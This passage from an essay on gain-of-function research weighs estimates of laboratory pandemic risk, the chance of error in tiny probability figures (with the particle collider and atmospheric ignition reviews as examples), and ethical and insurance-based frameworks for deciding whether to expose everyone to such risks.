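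Fouchier's argument that laboratories differ is stronger, and his critics agree that a risk assessment should give some credit for better precautions. He also has reason to doubt the highest death tolls, which assume that the altered virus would spread like a pandemic strain and still kill 60 percent of those infected. That is the share of confirmed human H5N1 cases that ended in death, and doctors may have missed many mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby call the question unsettled but see little evidence that the 60 percent figure is badly wrong.

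### What the official assessment could and could not measure

Gryphon Scientific, the firm whose findings on benefits Evans used, spent eight months assessing risks and benefits for the US government. Casagrande (2016) presented the results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team traced how equipment and people might fail, modelled how an infection might escape local control, and estimated the resulting deaths. The team found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious influenza viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic.

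The firm's clearest findings are comparisons. An influenza virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of those infected would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would be less dangerous than the 1918 virus. For bird flu, greater transmissibility among people was the only change that significantly increased the risk. That supports the critics' focus on transmissibility research, although Casagrande warns that nobody can convert a given increase in transmissibility among ferrets into a rate of spread in human cities.

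Theft and sabotage could also cause an outbreak. A thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start one than an infected laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their staff and can isolate them. The firm calculated that one such event every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all accidents combined. Neither Fouchier's figure nor his critics' includes deliberate release.

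The government had also asked for the absolute risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that the firm could not supply it because basic data were missing, including the number of high-containment laboratories in the United States. Human error was the main source of risk. For instance, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. But Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, so they borrowed most of their rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

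Others have drawn absolute figures from the firm's work anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* infers from it a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in the United States causes a pandemic. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three quarters of the research happens elsewhere, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year worldwide. Multiplying by four also assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones. The accident range for the entire United States is no higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory.

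More recent work has not filled the gap in the accident data. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, published in 2026, still relies on a count of more than 50 documented exposures to dangerous pathogens from 1975 to 2016. These exposures include a smallpox outbreak linked to a British university and three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The cases prove that viruses escape from laboratories, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many laboratories were operating and for how long. The paper also reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were altering bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals. At two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, 14 laboratories would have about a 24 percent chance of at least one infection in a decade.

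Direct studies of influenza laboratories are small. Investigators found no infections among laboratory workers in Germany who may have been exposed to H2N2 influenza. But *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* concludes that the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory is unknown, because the study tested so few people.

None of these calculations gives a probability of human extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing over a billion people before 2100 at 10 percent and the chance of one causing extinction at 2 percent. For natural pandemics, they put the chances at 5 percent and 0.05 percent. The figures for engineered pandemics include deliberate attacks. All of these estimates are guesses by people who had chosen to attend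 such a conference, and they can't be tested against any record of accidents.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A figure like one in 33 billion years raises a further question: how likely is it that the person who calculated it made a mistake? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that for very small risks this can matter more than the calculated figure. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. A decision-maker needs the probability overall, which is

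P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the argument is sound (A), and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The report looks careful, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and we think the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. The case where the report is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

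A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. The theory or the model can also be wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out reactions in one form of lithium.

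Under the formula, even a small chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed greatly raises the estimated risk. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000, and that if the argument is flawed, the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the lowest figure Lipsitch and Inglesby suggest. The risk is then about one in ten million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure. And 1 in 1,000 is much too low, since well-qualified epidemiologists have challenged almost all of his steps.

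If the calculated risk is 30 percent, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is smaller as that it is larger. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly smaller, while it could be much larger. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. They don't cancel out for a virus altered to spread between mammals, because it has a very plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe.

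Independent checks reduce the chance of error, but they require time and access. Klotz writes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015) that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand-page report, so he examined one chapter.

### The particle collider reviews

Physics has better theories and far more precise data than biosafety, yet the same problem appeared there. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the conditions that the physicists Glashow and Wilson listed for such a disaster: strangelets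 would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Physicists considered most of these unlikely.

Two groups of physicists, one for Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and the groups used this fact to calculate upper limits on the risk. CERN's main limit was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. Brookhaven's limits varied with the assumptions, and the weakest in its first report was about 1 in 10,000, which the reviewers said still left "a comfortable margin of error".

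In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found this reassurance indefensible. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth means an expected toll of 120 deaths. Brookhaven's revised report tightened its weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allows an expected toll of 60,000. The CERN group had also claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, but its limit was consistent with a high probability of disaster within that time.

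Kent stresses that these were limits, not estimates. The true risk might well be zero, as accepted theory implied. He objected that the reviewers had presented the limits as sufficient by themselves. After his criticism, the Brookhaven group dropped its reassuring descriptions and said it was not trying to judge what risk would be acceptable, though it still found the theoretical arguments compelling. According to *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), the group also conceded in its revised report that strangelets with certain properties would invalidate all the limits drawn from observation. By then the collider had been authorised, partly on the basis of the first version, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again. The press had lost interest after the original reports and, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), did not return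 to the story when the errors came out.

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out another flaw only after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. But the episode supports the point about error made by Ord and colleagues, who also count about 30 steps in the CERN group's argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of failing, far higher than the upper limit it was supposed to place on the risk.

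The reviewers of CERN's later Large Hadron Collider did better, because they gave several arguments that black holes would not be a danger. Any black hole the collider produced would be so small that it should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous black holes long ago. If that reasoning also failed, the survival of certain dense stars would show that a black hole could not consume the Earth quickly. Because someone who doubts one argument can fall back on the next, this case deserves more trust than a single tiny number, such as the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that one of the reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned in a talk. As *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) observes, the chance that an estimate this small is wrong is much greater than the estimate itself.

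### The benefits are no more certain

Supporters of dangerous experiments also have to estimate benefits through a chain of steps. For surveillance, the doubts Lipsitch and Galvani raise imply four steps: the mutations must matter in people, they must work the same way in wild strains, they must be detected early enough, and officials must act on them. If each step had a 50 percent chance of success, the experiments would benefit surveillance about 6 percent of the time.

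Fouchier defends his work by arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people, although he had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that if ferret results are a poor guide to people, they are also a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. The CDC did use mutations identified in ferret experiments to judge the threat from H7N9, and it sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of them in H5N1. But nobody knows whether the viruses it singled out were more dangerous than others, or therefore whether using the mutations improved its decisions.

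If critics assume, when they estimate the risk, that a virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people, they must allow some chance that the experiment has identified a real warning sign. But uncertainty about whether the virus would spread among people reduces the benefits of the research more than the risks. If the chance is 50 percent, an escape is half as dangerous as it would be if spread were certain. A warning sign that is wrong half the time may be worth much less than half as much as a reliable one, because every false alarm uses up money and attention.

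Casagrande describes his firm's biosafety assessment as quantitative and its biosecurity assessment as semi-quantitative, but uses neither word for its benefit assessment. To assess benefits, the firm investigated the published arguments on both sides and interviewed researchers, including people who work on vaccines and surveillance. It judged some coronavirus work critical, such as checking that a weakened vaccine virus cannot become dangerous again. For influenza, however, the chapter *Why Do Exceptionally Dangerous Gain-of-Function Experiments in Influenza?* argues that safer research had already produced similar versions of virtually every finding that supporters cite for its public health value. None of this gives an estimate of lives saved to compare with the expected deaths.

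### Deciding with a range this wide

A funder can't wait for better estimates, because refusing a grant is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risks from AI, makes the general point that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

Even an official who strongly favours Fouchier's argument can't call the risk negligible. Suppose the official thinks the argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's range applies if it isn't. The risk from one laboratory is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. Multiplying that by their estimated death tolls gives 20 to 140,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

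But the official can't conclude that the research does more harm than good either. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century. If each killed two million people, they would kill an average of 67,000 a year. An experiment that reduced this toll by 0.03 percent would save 20 lives a year, enough to offset the bottom of the range. Even preventing every natural pandemic would not offset the top. Nobody has shown whether the experiments would reduce deaths by even 0.03 percent.

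Comparisons of risk between experiments are more reliable than estimates of absolute risk. An official can apply the necessity condition without knowing the exact risk of making bird flu transmissible, because a computer model or a study of isolated viral proteins can't start a pandemic under any of the estimates.

Some of the uncertainty would be cheap to reduce. Ritterson and Casagrande propose a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, like the one American aviation has used since the 1970s, and experiments on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. They suggest spending $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. For risk assessments, Ord and colleagues recommend that one team estimate the risk while another looks for faults in its argument.

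Kent also argues that society should agree on a limit for acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. Brookhaven's reviewers had no such limit to meet, so they could calculate a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth and then decide for themselves that it was comfortable.

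## When is it permissible to expose everyone to a risk?

Suppose a research programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. That chance is the lowest that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for a single influenza laboratory causing a pandemic, and the death toll is near the bottom of their range. On average, the programme kills 1,000 people a year. But if the world's roughly eight billion people share the danger equally, each has about a 1 in 8 million chance of dying from it in any year.

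The programme's risk sounds intolerable when stated as a thousand expected deaths a year, but negligible when stated as a yearly 1 in 8 million chance of death for each person. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) reports that proposed limits below which a risk of death needs no attention are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The programme's yearly risk is below both limits, but Hansson discusses them in connection with lifetime risks. Over 80 years, the risk to each person would reach 1 in 100,000, with 80,000 expected deaths.

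The table compares the programme with three other activities.

| Activity | Chance of disaster in a year | Deaths in a disaster | Expected deaths a year | Yearly risk to each person exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research programme | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| A factory that poisons people in a town of 80,000 | Certain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 80 |
| A programme with a very small chance of causing extinction | 1 in 8 million | 8 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
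| A programme as likely as the first to end in disaster, but causing extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Someone who counts only expected deaths among people alive today will treat the first three activities alike. Someone who considers only the risk to each person will object to the factory much more readily than to the research programme, but will see no difference between the research programme and the activity with a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everybody.

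### Counting expected deaths

One simple answer is to permit the programme if, on average, it saves more lives than it ends. This follows from the general rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The rule counts everybody's life equally, and over many decisions it should save the most people. In Hansson's example, compulsory seat belts reduce the expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. Because there are so many accidents, actual deaths stay close to the expected number, so about 100 fewer people die each year.

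Luck doesn't even out for the research programme, which has a 99 percent chance of killing nobody over a century and a 1 percent chance of killing at least 10 million people. That averages at least 1,000 deaths a year, but no single year would have about 1,000 deaths. Selgelid compares this kind of choice to a bet on one roll of a die, in which you lose $100,000 on a six and win $20,001 on any other number. You gain 83 cents on average, but almost anyone who would have to sell a house to pay the loss would refuse.

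A defender of expected value can reply that governments make thousands of decisions about roads, medicines and laboratories, and that the gains and losses largely even out if they use the same rule for all of them. Hansson accepts this for ordinary risks but not for nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, which no number of other decisions could offset. Ten million deaths falls between these cases. If many programmes that risked such a loss ran for thousands of years, their results might approach the average, but no government will last that long.

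Hansson also objects that adding up expected deaths ignores who bears the danger. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so the rule requires sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The same concern for fairness makes the research programme look better than its expected death toll suggests, because no individual bears much of the danger.

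### Precaution and the burden of proof

People who distrust averages often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Selgelid says this would stop officials from ignoring an uncertain danger but would not necessarily rule out the research.

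A stronger version forbids any action that poses a serious danger of unknown likelihood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this incoherent, because inaction can be dangerous too. Genetically modified crops might do harm, for example, but they might also prevent famines. Sunstein prefers a rule against catastrophic dangers whose likelihood passes some threshold. Someone must choose that threshold. Selgelid also points out that this rule can contradict itself too, if doing the research and refusing it both carry a large enough chance of catastrophe.

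Another cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Selgelid uses invented numbers to show how it can conflict with expected value. In his example, there is a 10 percent chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people if a particular bird flu study is not done. The study has a 50 percent chance of producing measures that would cut that toll to 40 million. But it also adds a 1.1 percent chance of a pandemic through accident or misuse, including a 0.06 percent chance of one that kills 2.5 billion. The expected toll is 10 million deaths without the study and 9.66 million with it, so the study is the better option by expected value. It is still ruled out under maximin, because its worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths, compared with 100 million without it.

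But maximin would forbid the study even if the chance of the worst outcome were one in a trillion and the study were almost certain to save millions of lives. It would also forbid research whose worst outcome was only slightly worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing.

The most useful part of precaution concerns the burden of proof. By the statistical rule applied to Fouchier's estimate, the record alone could show that the programme's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 only after about 30,000 years without a disaster. The programme will go ahead if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but it never will if supporters have to prove from experience that it is safe. Hansson argues that how much evidence we require should depend on what is at stake. If I check a revolver and find it empty, I may say that I know it is unloaded, but I would still object if somebody pointed it at my head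 and asked to pull the trigger. Similarly, officials should act on early signs of danger even when the evidence is still too weak for a textbook to state the danger as fact.

The philosopher Steve Clarke asks what this adds to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which should already include plausible serious dangers. One answer is that such an analysis needs probabilities, and officials often have none they trust. They still need to know who must produce more evidence and whether the work may continue in the meantime.

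### The cost of refusing

When officials refuse research, people it would have saved can die. The bioethicist Nir Eyal points out in *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that some dangerous research is meant to prevent pandemics, so the badness of a pandemic is a reason both to allow such research and to refuse it. We should ask whether a study is more likely to cause a pandemic or to stop one.

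The research programme needs only a fairly small benefit to offset the deaths it causes. If natural influenza pandemics kill an average of 67,000 people a year, as in the earlier calculation, preventing 1.5 percent of those deaths would make up for the 1,000 that the programme causes. Some people would say it is worse for a laboratory to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If causing a death counts ten times as much, the programme must prevent about 15 percent. In either case, the benefit should include only deaths that safer research would not have prevented.

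Supporters also argue that nobody can list the benefits of research beforehand. Beard, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, quotes the group Scientists for Science, which argues that the results are often unexpected and build up over time. The reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus provides some evidence for this. Critics complained that the scientists had promised only vague benefits, but the scientists later credited the work with helping in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, find this plausible, though the scientists were judging their own work. Unexpected benefits are a reason to fund science in general, but they favour a dangerous study over a safe one only if dangerous studies produce more of them.

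### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up benefits and harms to different people. On his view, called contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. If we can either save Ann's life or spare other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, however many people would get one, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

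It is harder to say what counts as a complaint when nobody knows who will suffer. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for the ex ante view, that we should compare people's prospects as they stand before we act. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick chooses the second because it gives every child better prospects, although about 1,000 children will die. He can tell each family that he did what was best for their child given what he knew.

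Scanlon originally took the ex post view, which compares people's complaints in the eventual outcome. At least one child will almost certainly die under the second vaccine. That child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours the first vaccine. Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's argument.

On the ex ante view, each person has only a very weak complaint about the research programme, because it exposes them to a 1 in 8 million risk of death. But that complaint is enough to reject the programme if they get nothing in return. The programme is justified only if it improves each person's prospects by more than it worsens them, for instance by reducing their risk of death from natural influenza by more than 1 in 8 million. If everyone shares the danger and the benefit equally, this condition gives the same answer as counting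 expected deaths. The two approaches can give different answers when the danger falls on some people and the benefit on others.

The ex post view is hard to apply to the programme, because in most years nobody would die. If we ignore how unlikely the disaster is, the view forbids the programme and, for the same reason, many ordinary activities. We could instead discount the complaint by the chance that anybody dies. The strongest complaint is then equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death, 800 times stronger than on the ex ante view. But it would be just as strong if the disaster killed one person instead of 10 million, because this view doesn't add up deaths.

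Rüger thinks the ex ante view gives too much importance to ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, which kills the person inside, or at the other 25, which leaves those people disfigured but with lives nearly as good as before. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, Frick's view requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, and with Rüger's numbers everyone's prospects are better if the villain shoots at that box. On the ex ante view, you should then let the person inside die. Rüger doesn't understand why it should matter whether you can see who is in the weak box.

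His objection applies to the research programme too. If scientists discovered that only the 10 million people with a known genetic trait could die in a disaster, each of them would have a 1 in 10,000 risk every year and everybody else would have none. The expected toll would still be 1,000 deaths a year, but those 10 million people could now reject a programme they might have accepted before the discovery.

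Another objection to the ex ante view, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it can't explain why the victims of a socially useful but risky practice are owed reasonable compensation. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, defends the view in many public health cases, where saving the most people conflicts with saving those at greatest risk, but concludes that it may not be a complete ethics of risk.

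### A right not to be endangered

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people, and asks when something can override that right. The right can't be absolute, because you increase a stranger's risk of death whenever you drive through town. We also can't cancel it whenever the probability of harm is below some small threshold. As the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, under traditional theories of rights even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so these theories provide no principled way to decide which harms or probabilities are too small to matter.

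Hansson therefore considers several exceptions to the right. Allowing a risk whenever some people gain more than others lose would let a factory poison its neighbours for the country's benefit. Requiring each activity to benefit everyone it endangers would stop nearly all traffic, since most drivers do nothing for the pedestrians they put at risk. Another exception would let people exchange risks. For example, you and I could accept the danger from each other's driving, or each live near a factory that makes the other's goods. But this would also allow a society in which a protected upper class leaves all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that is only slightly better off than it would be alone. Hansson's final rule therefore permits a risk only if it is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

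Under this rule, the research programme's supporters would have to show that its risk is worthwhile for humanity and also justify it to a farmer in a country with few hospitals, who is more likely than most people to die in a pandemic and less likely to get a vaccine. They might say that the farmer benefits from medical science as a whole, even if this programme does little for her. That argument depends on what we count as part of the system. If we count all of science, we could excuse almost any single experiment, but if we count only research on dangerous influenza strains, the farmer may not benefit at all.

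Selgelid objects that an absolute demand for fairness could forbid research that greatly benefits nearly everyone, because no arrangement in an unequal world is fully fair. He suggests that imposing a risk is more acceptable when the system is more equitable. Hansson could answer that the funders can make the system fairer, for example by paying for vaccines in poor countries and agreeing beforehand to compensate the victims of an accident.

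The scientists don't intend anyone to die, and some moral traditions allow an action with a bad side effect if the good outweighs it. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke considers this defence of research that someone else might misuse. She concludes that scientists are still responsible for harms they foresee and make possible, so they must at least keep the danger as small as they can.

### When humanity itself is at stake

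A programme with a 1 in 8 million yearly chance of causing extinction has the same expected death toll among living people as the original programme, and poses the same risk to each of them. Unlike the original, it could also prevent all later generations from existing. If 80 billion people would otherwise live in the future, this adds an expected loss of 10,000 lives a year, ten times the expected toll among the living. The Future of Life Institute quotes this reasoning from a study of biological weapons: even a small reduction in a very low chance of extinction has great expected value, because all future lives are at stake.

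Eyal notes that some philosophers deny any obligation to bring happy people into existence. Another problem is that if the possible future is large enough, even the slightest chance of extinction outweighs every other consideration. Gene editing, computers and pipettes could all help someone make a weapon, yet few people think scientists should never have developed them. Eyal replies that the chance of a terrible outcome from today's biology is not tiny, so we needn't settle how to treat tiny chances. He grants that a pandemic would probably not cause extinction directly, though the collapse of institutions could lead to it later. His reply applies to the overall danger from biology, but not to a single programme with a chance of 1 in 8 million.

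Contractualism gives no obvious extra weight to extinction. People who never come to exist can't reject a principle, and each living person has the same complaint about being killed whether or not everyone else dies too. The living might also object to the loss of their descendants and of everything they hoped would outlast them, but it is unclear how much that adds to their complaint.

The philosopher Hans Jonas took a much stricter position, that we may never stake the existence of humanity. The best argument for this rule is that nobody owns the human future or can accept a bet on behalf of everyone who might live in it, whereas a gambler can risk his own money and perhaps his own life. The rule forbids the extinction programme, however great the benefits and however low the probability of extinction. It does not apply to the original programme, because more than 99 percent of humanity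 would survive the worst case.

Refusing permission might also endanger humanity. Suppose the programme adds a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction but removes a 2 in 8 million chance from another source. An absolute ban would then leave humanity in greater danger. Supporters of the ban could revise it to forbid only actions that increase the overall chance of extinction. But if avoiding extinction always comes first, we would have to let millions of people die whenever that reduced the chance of extinction by even one in a trillion. A more plausible rule gives extinction far more weight than its immediate death toll alone would justify, but not unlimited weight, and someone has to decide how much.

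### Selgelid's eight principles

Selgelid, who proposed an eight-principle framework for gain-of-function research, doesn't choose among these theories. He thinks it is reasonable to seek the best average result, to avoid the worst outcome, and sometimes to take a long shot at a great benefit, such as a vaccine against all influenza. Because people disagree about how to balance these aims, he thinks policy in a democracy should reflect the balance the public prefers.

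| Principle | What makes a study more acceptable |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | It addresses a more important public health question. |
| Proportionality | There is better reason to expect an answer, and benefits that outweigh the risks. |
| Minimization of risks | There is better reason to think that no safer research would do as much good, and the researchers take reasonable precautions. |
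| Manageability of risks | Society is better able to control the consequences if something goes wrong. |
| Justice | People share the risks and benefits more fairly, and victims receive compensation. |
| Good governance | The decision better reflects the public's values and attitude to risk. |
| Evidence | Decision-makers know more about the risks, the benefits and what the public wants. |
| International outlook | Other countries take part in the decision and accept the research. |

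Selgelid treats each principle as a matter of degree because he sees no clear point at which a question becomes important enough or a risk manageable enough. Our confidence about each also varies. And a strict condition could exclude too much, since it may be right to accept a danger we couldn't fully control if the research might protect us from a worse one.

This lets us compare two versions of the research programme with the same 1 in 10,000 risk. A version that shares its vaccines worldwide and has a compensation fund is more acceptable than one that keeps its results for one country, even if we don't know whether either should go ahead. Selgelid admits that for studies in the middle of the range there may be no clear right answer, and he doubts that any formula could supply one. But the framework has no special safeguard against extinction, so strong results on other principles might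 outweigh a small chance of it, a trade-off that Jonas's rule forbids.

### Making laboratories pay for the risk

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, propose that an independent assessor estimate a project's expected damage in money and add it to the cost of the grant. Reviewers would then ask, as they already do, whether the science is worth the money. Scientists would judge the merit of the work, specialists would estimate the risk, and the public, through legislatures and courts, would influence how much weight the harm is given.

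Other people usually pay for a laboratory's accidents. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Pirbright in England, where badly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Nobody could prove that a particular party had been negligent, so the government paid for the slaughter of animals, while farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. A laboratory that had to pay for the risk beforehand would have a reason to repair its drains or choose a safer experiment.

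One way to set the price is to make laboratories legally liable for accidents, even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance, because a university could never pay for the damage from a pandemic itself. The insurer would have reason to estimate the risk accurately, since it would lose money by charging too little. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge laboratories for it, using the monetary values that governments already place on preventing a death. This charge would also work for deliberate misuse, where a court might never establish which laboratory's research had helped the attacker.

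If a government values each life at $10 million, the research programme's charge is $10 billion a year. That is more than the annual budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, so hardly any funder would pay it.

Insurance would produce a very different price. Ten million deaths at $10 million each is a loss of $100 trillion, and Farquhar and colleagues say that even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, could not survive a catastrophic pandemic. They therefore suggest capping the liability. If the cap were $10 billion and the yearly chance of the disaster were 1 in 10,000, the insurer's expected payment would be $1 million a year. A premium near that level would cover only a ten-thousandth of the expected harm, so the cap would remove most of the laboratory's reason to guard against the worst disasters.

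The American nuclear industry has had a similar arrangement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must buy as much insurance as the market offers, and together they must cover more than $10 billion of further losses. But they don't have to set that money aside, so the industry carries a large uninsured risk. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that bonds whose investors lose their money in a catastrophe could raise the limit. No insurance scheme could compensate anyone for extinction, however, and they accept that regulators would remain essential for the most extreme risks.

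Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, goes further and would allow risky pandemic research only if private companies will insure it. Research that no company would insure would be banned, but insurers might refuse for reasons unrelated to the danger of a particular study. Farquhar and colleagues note that the market would be small and that modeling the risk could cost more than an insurer would earn.

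A public charge avoids this problem and needs no cap, but it would not compensate the victims in full. If the disaster came after ten years, the programme would have paid $100 billion towards a $100 trillion loss. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave open whether the money should stay in the country that collects it, although most of the people at risk live elsewhere. The size of the charge also depends entirely on the risk estimate. If the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the programme owes $10 billion a year, but under Fouchier's estimate of less than one escape in 33 billion years, it would owe at most about $3,000 a year.

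## Who decided on nuclear weapons research, and on what grounds?

In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, warned that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. As far as Kent can tell, this was the first time scientists seriously considered whether an experiment might end life on Earth.

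### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Berkeley meeting, took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that the two men met at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and discussed the danger that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that only further experiments could rule it out. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, estimated that the chance was very low. But by July 1945, when the project exploded its first bomb, in New Mexico, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. James Conant, a chemist who helped to direct the project, saw the flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

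In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a secret report, LA-602. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly through X-rays emitted by fast electrons, and these X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the "safety factor". Where they had no data they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows. The safety factor still stayed above one at every temperature, so the fire would always die out. It fell as the temperature rose, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could heat enough air to bring it close to one. With bombs that large, collisions between electrons and light would remove still more energy.

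"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the air. But it could not rule out a more complicated kind of burning, and it called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, most of the remaining risk lay in the chance that the argument was wrong.

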